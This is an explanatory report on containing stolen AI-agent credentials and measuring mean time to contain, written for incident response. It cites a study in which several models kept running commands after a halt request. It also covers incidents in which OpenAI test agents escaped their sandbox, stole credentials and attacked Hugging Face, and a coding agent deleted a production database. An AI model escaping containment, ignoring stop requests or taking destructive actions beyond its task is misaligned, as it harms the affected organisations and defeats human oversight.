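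The company also has to decide how much evidence is enough to restrict the second agent. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues that a system needs an explicit rule for whether a change in one agent's security status restricts the agents below it before anyone revokes a credential. In the accounts-payable example, a credible alarm could put both agents into restricted mode at once, and the company could then revoke credentials if the evidence holds up.

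None of these methods finds a credential that the issuer never recorded as a descendant. They could miss the application credential from the CISA exercise, for example, if the records didn't connect it to the stolen refresh token. Revoking a chain of tokens would also not stop any job that a service had already accepted from the second agent.

### Asking the agent to stop

It would be simpler to tell the agent to stop and let it wind up its own work. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests how often agents comply with such a request. Munirathinam designed a short standard message that a server can show to an automated visitor. The message asks the visitor to withdraw or, if it is already working, to halt, but does not block any action.

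In the withdrawal test, five models each had 20 attempts at checking the free disk space on a server whose login notice prohibited automated access. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times. Llama 3.3 70B registered the notice in only three attempts and withdrew in none of them. In a smaller test, GPT-4o usually went ahead when its instructions said that the owner had authorized the check.

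Stopping agents partway through a task was harder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received the halt message after their first or second command in a routine server health check. The message appeared in a command's output in half of the 40 trials and in the conversation, where instructions normally come from, in the other half. Neither model stopped in any trial. They never mentioned the message when it came in command output, and when it came in the conversation they always acknowledged it but still ran about two and a half more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same task with the message in command output.

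Munirathinam then compared asking agents to stop with forcing them to stop, using six models on a separate simulated task. When he left the decision to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28. When the software running the agent checked for the halt message and ended the run itself, all 120 runs stopped. It stopped none of the 60 runs without a halt message. The perfect score follows from the design, because the model got no further turn.

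GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and newer models seem to respond better to being told that circumstances have changed. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs when it was not told that it no longer had authority, and in one of 36 when it was. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the number fell from 30 to zero. The notices were plain statements of fact, and the models' instructions already forbade unauthorized changes, so these results are not directly comparable with Munirathinam's results for a halt request.

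Asking an agent to stop would not be enough even if agents complied more reliably. A small Qwen model still made 15 unauthorized changes in the runs with notices, and it had sent 12 of them before the notice could arrive. A request to the agent also doesn't reach a thief who is using the agent's credentials.

After the block is in place, the agent can no longer send payments, but responders can still ask it which jobs it started and which it left unfinished. It may be able to report these, which would give responders a first list of jobs to cancel. The list won't include anything the thief submitted, so responders still have to search the queue at each service.

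## How is mean time to contain calculated?

Once every service refuses the stolen credentials and responders have cleared the queues, the company can record how long containment took. Mean time to contain (MTTC) is the sum of these times divided by the number of incidents. If incident i took tᵢ minutes and there were n incidents,

MTTC = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) ÷ n

The difficult part is deciding when each incident starts and ends, and which incidents to include.

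### Other time measures

Suppose a thief copies an agent's token at minute 0. A monitoring system raises an alert at 240, and an engineer acknowledges it at 243 and gives the stop order at 250. The last service still accepting the token starts refusing it at 251. The agent resumes operation with new credentials at 600.

| Measure | Start | Finish | Minutes in this incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Theft | Alert | 240 |
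| Time to acknowledge | Alert | Engineer's acknowledgment | 3 |
| Time to respond | Alert | Stop order | 10 |
| Time to contain | Depends on the definition | Containment | 251, 11 or 1 |
| Time to recover | Theft | Agent's return to work | 600 |

Averaged over many incidents, these become mean time to detect (MTTD), mean time to acknowledge (MTTA) and so on. MTTR is the most confusing abbreviation. The security company Filigran notes that the R can mean "respond" (10 minutes here) or "recover" (600 minutes). Other teams use it for "repair" or "resolve". Rootly, which sells incident-management software, says engineers with an MTTA target can acknowledge alerts quickly without dealing with them any sooner.

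### When the clock starts

Containing this incident took 251 minutes measured from the theft, 11 minutes from the alert and 1 minute from the stop order. A kill-switch vendor could truthfully advertise a one-minute containment time even though the thief had access for more than four hours.

Published definitions of mean time to contain (MTTC) differ on when to start counting. The security company Rapid7's guide, *What Is Mean-Time-to-Contain (MTTC)?*, counts from detection. Rootly counts from the start of the incident to its resolution. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives a mean of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it, so its MTTC begins at identification. Counted from the start of the breach, the figure would be 241 days. Hoffman (2018) describes another breach report that gives 66 days from occurrence to detection and measures containment, investigation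 and notification separately.

VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents, avoids the choice by keeping the dates themselves. According to Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair Is Not Always A Useful Security Metric*, VERIS grew out of work on Verizon's annual breach report. Its timeline has separate entries for the first compromise, the first removal of data, discovery, and containment or restoration, so an analyst can calculate several intervals from one record. Combining containment with restoration is a weakness, because the two are almost six hours apart in the example.

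NIST revised its general incident response guide in 2025 and may update it for AI. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asks which example incidents should motivate new guidance but does not propose a time measure.

Measuring from the alert can make better detection look like worse containment. Suppose a more sensitive monitor raises the alert at minute 60, but on weaker evidence, so the engineer needs 30 minutes to decide. The engineer orders the stop at minute 90, and the agent is contained at minute 91. The thief has access for 91 minutes instead of 251, yet the time from alert to containment rises from 11 minutes to 31.

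A company should measure time to contain from the stop order to judge the kill switch alone, or from the theft to judge the whole response. It should record the time of each event and state which interval it is reporting.

The time of the theft is often an estimate. At the invented company, nobody saw the thief open the log file at 10:05. Investigators would know only that the tokens entered the file after 10:00 and that a false payment went out at 10:15. Containment came at 11:00, so it took between 45 and 60 minutes, and investigators should record that range instead of choosing one end.

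Public records of outages have similar gaps. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), a blog analysis of 591 incidents, leaves out some notices whose durations were unclear. In one notice, unexpected behavior "was noted" between two times almost 17 hours apart. Those times could mark when the fault occurred or only when someone observed it.

### What counts as proof of containment

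Rapid7's examples of containment include isolating machines, blocking traffic and disabling credentials. Any of these actions can fail or solve only part of the problem, as ending the agent's process did at the invented company. Pressing the kill switch only orders a stop, so containment has to be confirmed by checking that every service refuses requests made with the old credentials.

One way to collect this evidence is to keep a copy of the stolen token in protected storage. A test program uses the copy to send a harmless request to each service every five seconds, starting at the stop order. The token stopped working between the last accepted request and the next refused one, and this gives the time to within five seconds.

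The program should keep testing for longer than the longest cache time, because a service's servers may start rejecting the token at different times. It should also send the same request with a valid token. If the service rejects both tokens, it may be down, and the stolen token could work again when the service recovers.

These tests cover only new requests made with that token. Responders must also confirm that the refresh token no longer works, that every credential the thief created is invalid, and that none of the thief's jobs are still queued. If the result is indeterminate, as Zhu and Wang define the term, the company should leave the finishing time blank.

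The clock should stop at containment, even though work continues. *Incident Response*, course notes from Portland State University, treats eradication, the removal of whatever the attacker left behind, as a separate step. Antimetal, a software vendor, describes the same problem of deciding when to stop the clock for outages. A team might stop it on restoring service, installing a permanent fix or signing off its review.

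### Five incidents with a mean of 40 minutes

If a company contains five incidents in 2, 3, 4, 6 and 185 minutes, all measured from the theft, its MTTC is the total of 200 minutes divided by five, or 40 minutes. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is 4 minutes.

Four of the five incidents ended within 6 minutes and one lasted more than three hours, but the mean would also be 40 minutes if every incident had taken 40 minutes. The median of 4 minutes describes the four short incidents well, but it would not change if the longest incident had lasted six days.

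The mean has a practical advantage over the median: the means of consecutive stages add up to the mean for the whole period, while medians generally don't. IBM, for example, can add its mean of 181 days to identify a breach and its mean of 60 days to contain it to get a mean of 241 days for both stages.

Even the mean understates what people caught in an incident experience, because a long incident affects more of them. Brooker (2026) gives a formula for this. If X is the length of an incident and E means the average, someone who arrives at a random moment during an incident will wait, on average,

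E[X²] ÷ (2E[X])

If the agent stays restricted until containment, an employee who needs it can expect to wait about 86 minutes, more than twice the MTTC. That figure is the average of the squared times for the five incidents, 6,858, divided by 80.

### Missing and extra incidents

If the company calculates its MTTC while the longest incident is still open and counts only finished incidents, the result is 15 ÷ 4, or 3.75 minutes, instead of 40. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, which covers outages at a software company, counts only incidents with a recorded time of resolution. This keeps later paperwork out of the figures, but it also leaves out a long incident until it is over.

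If the open incident has already lasted 120 minutes, the mean for all five must be at least 27 minutes, and the median will be 4 minutes however long the incident continues. The company should therefore publish the average along with the number of open incidents and how long each has been open.

Undetected thefts are harder to deal with because they don't appear in the records. IBM's sample has the same gap, since it consists of organizations that knew about their breaches. When a company finds an old theft, its MTTC can rise sharply. If the company in the example discovers and contains a sixth theft that began 30 days earlier, its mean from theft to containment rises from 40 minutes to about five days. This makes its response look much worse, even though the company now knows more about its thefts.

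Counting false alarms has the opposite effect and lowers the average. In the earlier example, 9 of the 109 alarms were real thefts. If each theft took 40 minutes to contain and the system dealt with each of the 100 false alarms in one minute, the average over all 109 would be about 4 minutes.

Di Chiappari's *Rethinking MTTR* describes how targets can lead teams to close incidents early or split one incident into several. If the company recorded its 185-minute incident as five incidents of 37 minutes each, its MTTC would fall from 40 minutes to 22 without anyone working faster. Rootly's *Incident response metrics* recommends excluding duplicates and false alarms and counting a reopened incident only once.

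### The statistical case against the mean

Even with consistent records, a mean incident time can change by chance. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report that Google published in 2021, argues that mean recovery times are poorly suited to judging trends or making decisions about production incidents. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping large online services running.)

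Davidovič used data on outages at three companies, which had 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents according to Nash's slides, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022). He repeatedly split the incidents at random into two groups, shortened the times in one group to imitate an improvement, and compared the two means. When he shortened the times by 10%, the means did not reliably show the improvement, and they often differed even when he changed nothing.

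Most outages are short and a few are very long, so the group that gets more of the long ones by chance tends to have the higher mean. A 10% reduction is small compared with the difference this creates between the means.

Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, reports a similar result from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports about software failures that she started. Her team used about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies and shortened half of them in each simulation. In about a third of the simulations, the mean moved the wrong way. According to InfoQ, VOID's first annual report, in 2021, covered more than 1,800 reports from almost 600 organizations and found that 53% of incidents ended within two hours.

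Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) shows how easily chance can look like a trend. Each monthly figure in its simulation is the average of 25 incident times drawn from the same distribution. Chance alone makes the first year appear to contain a bad third month, a steady improvement until the eighth and a sharp decline in the twelfth.

The criticism sometimes goes too far. According to CSO, a security publication, the 2022 VOID report found that a 10% reduction did not reliably lower the mean "regardless of sample size". In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff tested how many incidents are needed to find a statistically significant difference between two groups' geometric means, which are less sensitive to extreme values than ordinary means. He drew the times from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, with a median of about 70 minutes.

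| True reduction | Incidents in each group | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

An organization with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of records before a change and 40 years after it to detect a 10% improvement in mean time to contain. It would need one year before and one year after to detect a 50% improvement.

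Benninghoff's test is stricter than Nash's and uses a different average, but sample size also matters for the ordinary mean. With his distribution and 100 incidents in each group, the group whose times were cut by 10% would still have the higher mean roughly a third of the time. With 4,000 in each group, this would happen about 1% of the time. The VOID result is therefore a sound warning about the sample sizes companies usually have. Surfing Complexity considers the possibility that the times follow a power law. If they do, more data might not help, because some power laws have no finite mean for the average to approach.

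### From outages to breaches

Davidovič and Nash studied outages, and Nash contrasts VOID with databases of security breaches. CSO and Dark Reading still apply the criticism to security teams. It plausibly applies to them, but the outage studies don't test that.

Some indirect evidence suggests that breaches follow a similar pattern. Benninghoff cites a 2022 report from the Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, which found that financial losses from breaches closely follow a lognormal distribution. Containment times may be distributed differently, though.

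Small samples are a bigger problem for breaches. According to Benninghoff's summary of Cyentia's research, an organization has a large public breach only about once every 3 to 10 years, so an average of one company's own breaches is almost useless for detecting a change in its response.

Surveys of many companies provide more data, but they have other weaknesses. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* puts the mean time to identify and contain a breach at 247 days, up 2.5% from 241 days. The law firm Baker Donelson describes this as the first rise in five years. However, IBM says in its 2025 edition that its sampling method doesn't allow margins of error and that it studies different organizations each year, so a change this small may reflect only which organizations took part.

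The criticism that incident durations are unsuitable for statistical analysis applies least to the kill-switch enforcement part of containment. Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024) makes this criticism on the grounds that an incident is a period when a system is out of control. That may well be true of discovering and investigating a theft. But an automated stop should work in much the same way each time, cache times and token lifetimes limit how long it can take, and a company can repeat it in live drills until it has enough data.

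The required number of incidents also depends on where the clock starts. For Benninghoff's kind of test, the number needed in each group for a 95% chance of detecting a change is roughly

n = 26σ² ÷ [ln(new time ÷ old time)]²

Here σ, which Benninghoff sets at 1.25, is the spread of the logarithms of the times. For a 10% reduction, the formula gives about 3,700, close to the 4,000 in his simulation.

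Suppose a new kill switch reduces enforcement time from 38 minutes to 35 seconds. If the company measures from the stop order, a handful of drills before and after would be enough to detect a change this large. If it measures from the theft, and the theft takes 240 minutes to detect and another 10 to act on, the total falls from 288 minutes to about 251, or 13%. To detect that reduction, the company would need about 2,100 incidents before the change and as many after it, if the total times had the same spread.

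### Medians, percentiles and separate classes

Rootly's guide recommends publishing the median and the 90th percentile, the time within which 90% of incidents end, next to the mean. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud business used percentiles where data were sparse or contained extreme values. These figures describe the incidents more fully but do not solve the problem of detecting change. According to Benninghoff, Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile did not work well for that either. With only five incidents, a 90th percentile also adds little to the longest time.

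Benninghoff prefers the geometric mean for summarizing a typical incident. For the five example incidents, it is the fifth root of 2 × 3 × 4 × 6 × 185, or about 7.7 minutes. The 185-minute incident affects it much less than it affects the ordinary mean, so the geometric mean is also a poor warning of rare, long incidents.

A company can instead count how many incidents stay within a limit. For its more severe incidents, GitLab aims to mitigate more than 80% within 30 minutes, and separately tracks incidents that last longer than 60 minutes. An open incident counts as a failure as soon as it passes the limit, so leaving it unresolved can't improve the score. In the example, 4 of 5 incidents (80%) ended within 30 minutes. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 28% to 99%.

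Separating incidents into classes often explains more than a better average does. Suppose the four short incidents involved services that accept revocations, and the 185-minute incident involved an outside payment firm that does not. The class averages are 3.75 and 185 minutes. If two of the next five incidents involve the payment firm and the class averages stay the same, the overall MTTC rises from 40 minutes to 76. The company responds as quickly as before, but a larger share of its incidents depend on the payment firm.

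Nash would drop MTTR and have teams study each incident in depth, counting things like the people involved and the near misses. Such a review could reveal that the payment firm ignores revocations, which an average would not show. But the company still needs timed results to check whether its kill switch meets a 35-second limit. With only five incidents, it can publish all five times, along with the class of each incident and the events that started and stopped the clock.

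## How long has containment taken in real incidents?

The misuse of Drift's stolen tokens in August 2025 is the real incident closest to the invented company's, because outsiders copied an AI agent's tokens and used them from their own machines. Published accounts give the day of each main event but not the minute, so they only partly separate detection (first misuse to first alert), decision (alert to stop order) and enforcement.

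### Twelve days with Drift's tokens

Drift, Salesloft's sales chat agent, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, chiefly Salesforce, which stores customer records. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that intruders entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. If the intruders took the tokens before the end of June, they held them for at least 39 days before the first known use.

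The thieves took data from Salesforce accounts from August 8 until at least August 18, according to Google researchers cited by Krebs on Security (2025). On August 20, Salesloft told customers, "Today, we detected a security issue in the Drift application". *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025), a blog post by the security company Field Effect, dates Salesloft's confirmation to August 19. According to a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial center, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked all Drift-related tokens on August 20.

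The thieves had 12 days from first known use to revocation. Detection took 11 or 12 of those days. Decision and enforcement together took less than two days and may have taken only minutes, but calendar dates are too coarse to show how long each took.

The revocation may also have come too late to interrupt any theft, because the thieves may already have had what they wanted. The last theft that Google dated was on August 18, two days before the revocation, though Google said "at least" August 18, so there may have been later ones.

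On August 9, the thieves also used Drift's tokens for Google's email service to read email. Google's investigation confirmed this on August 28, according to a company update quoted by The Stack (2025). Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that Google revoked the tokens and disabled Drift's connection, but the date of the revocation is unknown. If Google acted only on August 28, the email tokens worked for 19 days after their first known misuse, a week longer than the Salesforce tokens.

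Estimates of the number of affected organizations differ slightly. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* gives "up to 700", while BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* and Kovalsky give figures above 700.

### Passwords and keys inside the stolen records

Field Effect reports that the thieves searched Salesforce support cases, accounts and user records for more credentials, and extracted AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Canceling Drift's token does not disable an AWS key already copied from a support case. Each copied key can start another incident, which ends only when the key's owner replaces it.

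Customers had to work out for themselves which secrets their records contained. The thieves made this harder by deleting their queries after running them, according to ADGM. Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every service connected to their Drift account, without waiting for proof that a particular credential had leaked.

Many customers learned of the theft well after the revocation. According to Krebs on Security, Salesloft's August 20 alert told customers that they needed to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens, but didn't mention the theft. Google warned the public on August 26. The six-day delay was in notifying victims, so it doesn't count toward the time to contain the Drift tokens. It matters for the copied passwords and keys, because customers have little reason to replace them until they hear of the theft.

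### The July attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has a much fuller record, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, published timelines. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and they went beyond the test's limits. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions. No outside thief was involved, but the attack looked much like the work of one to Hugging Face, since the agents got in partly with credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet.

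The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last recovered action comes from Hugging Face's timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
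| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads responders to ExploitGym, but the run continues |
| July 5, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after Artifactory fails |
| July 6, 01:16 | A rebuilt Artifactory goes into service |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| July 10, 09:41 | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal secrets to an agent |
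| July 13, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about activity on its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20, 00:55 | Responders delete an administrator account that an agent had created |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 57.6 hours, counted from the first confirmed leak of its secrets. Hugging Face's timeline starts at 02:28 on July 9 and covers almost 108 hours, but that includes the agents' escape from OpenAI and their work on other companies' machines.

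The intrusion's end time is approximate. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology firm noze, places the agents' last action after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents used as a base, so the final entries could be failed attempts.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, gives no time for the first alert but refers to detecting the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, July 13, at the earliest, detection took at least 43 hours, and no more than about 14 hours passed between the alert and the last recovered action. This is an inference from one phrase, but it fits the other evidence that the weekend delayed the response. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions took place on Saturday and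 Sunday, according to noze's daily counts. Hugging Face's repairs included making sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The accounts differ on how well detection worked. Hugging Face credits an AI-assisted system with finding the attack by connecting separate warning signs. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or connected them during the attack. Both could be right if the system connected the signals late.

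Containment required revoking credentials as well as cutting the network connection. By 05:04 on July 11, 26 minutes after the first leak, an agent had posted Hugging Face's production credentials on a message board that other agents could read. The agents later obtained a Hugging Face signing key and forged tokens with it, so revoking only the stolen tokens would not have been enough. Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the affected credentials by July 16, but it does not say when it did so.

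On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it already had, which is how OpenAI realized that its own agents were behind the breach. OpenAI's later report mentions only two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. This exchange took place a week after the last recovered action. The week is a delay in notifying the victim, and counting it as containment time would wrongly suggest that the agents kept their access to Hugging Face until July 20.

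### Two slow responses at OpenAI

OpenAI had an earlier chance to act when its monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, between 4 and 28 hours after the agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. About eight days later, Artifactory failed under the agents' heavy use, and responders repairing it found the unauthorized administrator account.

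The alert was correct and fairly quick, so nearly all of this delay was decision time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Once responders opened an incident on July 5, they moved much faster. They took Artifactory offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running within five and a half hours. But OpenAI restarted the cyber evaluations on July 7, and by 12:06 a.m. on July 8, agents had reached the internet again. Counting the incident as contained when the rebuilt server started would give a short containment time, even though containment failed soon after the evaluations resumed.

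OpenAI's next relevant alert came on July 19, about 11 and a half days after the agents regained internet access. It concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had cut off its intruders six days earlier, so OpenAI's monitoring played no part in containing that breach.

Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after that alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine Artifactory ran on, and created a new administrator account. One agent solved its assigned test at 17:34, three minutes before the stop began.

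Enforcement then took longer than the decision. Responders deleted the new administrator account 7 hours and 18 minutes after they started stopping runs. In the first hours of July 20, they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym launches by July 20. It reported shutting down the main family of research models by July 23, but found one more version running and stopped it on July 29. The report doesn't identify when the last usable credential stopped working, so enforcement took at least 7 hours and 18 minutes.

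One of the credentials behind the July 19 attack was the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens, which agents had stolen on July 13. On July 19, agents running a different model found the key material in a readable part of the server's storage and used it to make themselves a valid administrator token. Stopping every agent that took part in the first theft would not have prevented this, so OpenAI needed to replace the key.

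### The September training run

In September 2026, another OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its training environment's internet restrictions. NDTV reports that monitoring detected the behavior and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for about 2.5 more hours.

Acknowledging the alert did not stop the run. OpenAI says the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", which suggests that staff may have assumed the run was allowed because it was still going.

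We don't know how long the model had been misbehaving before the alert, or whether the 2.5 hours began with the alert, its acknowledgment or the failed automatic stop. The published account also doesn't separate the time spent deciding to stop the run from the time spent stopping it, so it's unclear what needed fixing. If staff agreed within minutes to stop the run but took two hours to find a way to do it, a faster switch such as Control Room would have removed most of the delay. They needed a clearer rule about who decides if they instead spent two hours unsure whether to stop the run and then ended it in minutes. OpenAI's mention of confusion suggests that this uncertainty caused at least some of the delay.

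### A computer isolated in 128 seconds

Microsoft describes a much faster response at QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more harmful code. Microsoft's Defender software then automatically cut the employee's computer off from the network.

Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender compared them and decided to isolate the computer at 09:25:02, started the procedure at 09:25:16 and completed it at 09:25:28. The process took 128 seconds with no person involved, of which 102 went to the decision and 26 to enforcement.

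Microsoft says Defender isolates a device only when it is confident enough to maintain 99% precision, meaning about 99 of every 100 isolated devices should be compromised. A high threshold makes sense because isolation stops an employee's work, but comparing several signals takes time.

The 128 seconds exclude everything before the first alert. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, which would put isolation about three and a half to 55 minutes later. Elsewhere, the same account puts the file's execution at about 09:23:20, so the starting time is unclear.

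This is also a single success chosen by Microsoft, which sells the product, and it involves an employee's computer rather than an AI agent. Microsoft warns that isolating only the device or restricting only the user's account leaves gaps, but it gives no time for shutting off the account in this case.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Reports about PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, describe an even shorter time. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database and its backups in nine seconds.

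The 9-second figure comes from a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane (lifeof_jer), titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent made a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and "It took 9 seconds." Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* and other press reports repeat his account. The incident record in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the same figure in an AI-generated summary. These reports add little independent evidence because the figure traces back to Crane, who has a complaint against both Cursor and Railway.

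The nine seconds are also the duration of the damage, not the time to contain it. Nobody ordered the agent to stop, and the deletion ran to completion. According to Hackread, the agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment and misused an API token with full access. As in the OpenAI incident, the agent exceeded its task, and no outsider stole the credential. How long the token remained valid afterward is unknown.

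MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the company eventually got its data back. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, but that measures recovery time rather than containment time.

### Where the time went

An average of these times would mean little, because they don't all start and end at the same events. The cases are also a biased sample. Microsoft chose to publish a fast success, while Salesloft and OpenAI had to explain failures that had harmed other companies.

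The table measures detection time from the first known misuse for Drift, from the first confirmed leak of secrets for Hugging Face, and from when the agents regained internet access for OpenAI's July 19 alert.

| Incident | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's Salesforce tokens, August 2025 | 11 to 12 days | Unknown | Unknown; less than 2 days including decision | Detection |
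| OpenAI's Artifactory server, June 26 to July 6, 2026 | 4 to 28 hours | About 8 days | At most 5.5 hours, but the agents soon got out again | Decision |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unknown; probably at least 43 hours | Unknown | Unknown; probably at most 14 hours including decision | Probably detection |
| OpenAI's own systems, July 2026 | 11.5 days | 5 hours 34 minutes | At least 7 hours 18 minutes | Detection |
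| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; about 2.5 hours including decision | Unknown |
| QNET computer, Microsoft's account | Unknown; zero if the clock starts at the alert | 102 seconds | 26 seconds | Decision, if the clock starts at the alert |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Unknown | No stop order | None; the deletion finished in 9 seconds | Not applicable |

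## Does a shorter time to contain mean less damage?

Companies measure time to contain because they expect faster containment to limit the damage. It does in some thefts, but in others nearly all the damage happens before anyone could plausibly give a stop order.

The argument for measuring time to contain is that prevention sometimes fails, and an intruder who stays longer can copy more data and find more credentials. IBM calls breaches inevitable "on a long enough timeline" and advises companies to plan for limiting the damage as well as blocking attacks. Troy Bettencourt, the head of IBM's X-Force security group, told CyberScoop in 2025 that shorter breaches give attackers "fewer chances" to reach sensitive systems.

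A company also has more control over its time to contain than over whether anyone attacks it. It can shorten token lifetimes or decide in advance who gives the stop order. The number of breaches is a less useful guide to how well it would respond, because a company with none last year may just have been lucky.

### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first system they entered to a second one, an interval known as breakout time. The company describes this as a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout it observed took 27 seconds. In another intrusion from the same research, the intruders began taking data out within four minutes of first access (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

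*Precision Privilege Containment in the Era of High-Velocity Adversaries* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that in the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025, intruders removed data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes the year before. The figures come from the company's own incident response report. The other three-quarters took longer, so 72 minutes is not typical.

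Both companies sell security products, and neither set of cases is a random sample of intrusions. The averages also don't apply directly to a stolen agent token. A thief who copies a payment token doesn't need to break into a second system, because the token already gives access to the payment system. At the invented company, the thief copied the tokens at 10:05 and sent the first false payment ten minutes later.

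### IBM's comparison of fast and slow breaches

People often cite IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study as evidence that slow responses cost more. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the 2026 edition, and IBM sponsored and analyzed it (IBM, 2026). The study covers breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026, which cost an average of $4.99 million each.

According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), organizations took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. Breaches that took more than 200 days in total cost an average of $5.65 million, 31% more than the $4.32 million average for shorter ones.

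IBM's idea of containment includes more than cutting off a thief's access. When it announced the previous edition, IBM (2025) described the breach lifecycle as the time to identify and contain a breach, including restoring services. Under that definition, a company could revoke every stolen credential on the first day and still record a long lifecycle because it took months to rebuild its systems.

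The 2025 edition also left out breaches of fewer than 2,960 records or more than 113,620. It counted an event as a breach only if it put confidential records at risk, so it would exclude a case in which a thief sent false payments without touching such records. IBM believed its sample leaned toward organizations with more mature security programs.

The difference was similar in earlier editions, which used other cutoffs. Insurance-Canada.ca's *IBM & Ponemon Institute Study Reveals Rising Data Breach Costs* (2016) gives average costs of $3.23 million for breaches identified within 100 days and $4.38 million for those that took longer. Two years later, companies that contained a breach within 30 days saved more than $1 million, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Hidden Costs of Data Breaches Increase Expenses for Businesses*.

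The repeated finding suggests that longer breaches tend to cost more. It doesn't show that costs jump at day 200, although SecureWorld describes the latest result as a "200-day cost cliff". If costs rise gradually with time, the group of longer breaches will have the higher average cost wherever the researchers draw the line.

### What else could explain the difference

The published averages don't support SecureWorld's claim that speed accounts for almost all of the difference between the fast and slow groups. SecureWorld bases this claim on the two groups having the same kinds of breach in the same industries. Figures from IBM's 2025 edition show that the kind of breach matters for both time and cost.

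| Breach | Mean days to identify and contain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data spread across several environments | 276 | $5.05 million |
| Attack through a vendor or supplier | 267 | $4.91 million |
| Compromised credentials | 246 | $4.67 million |
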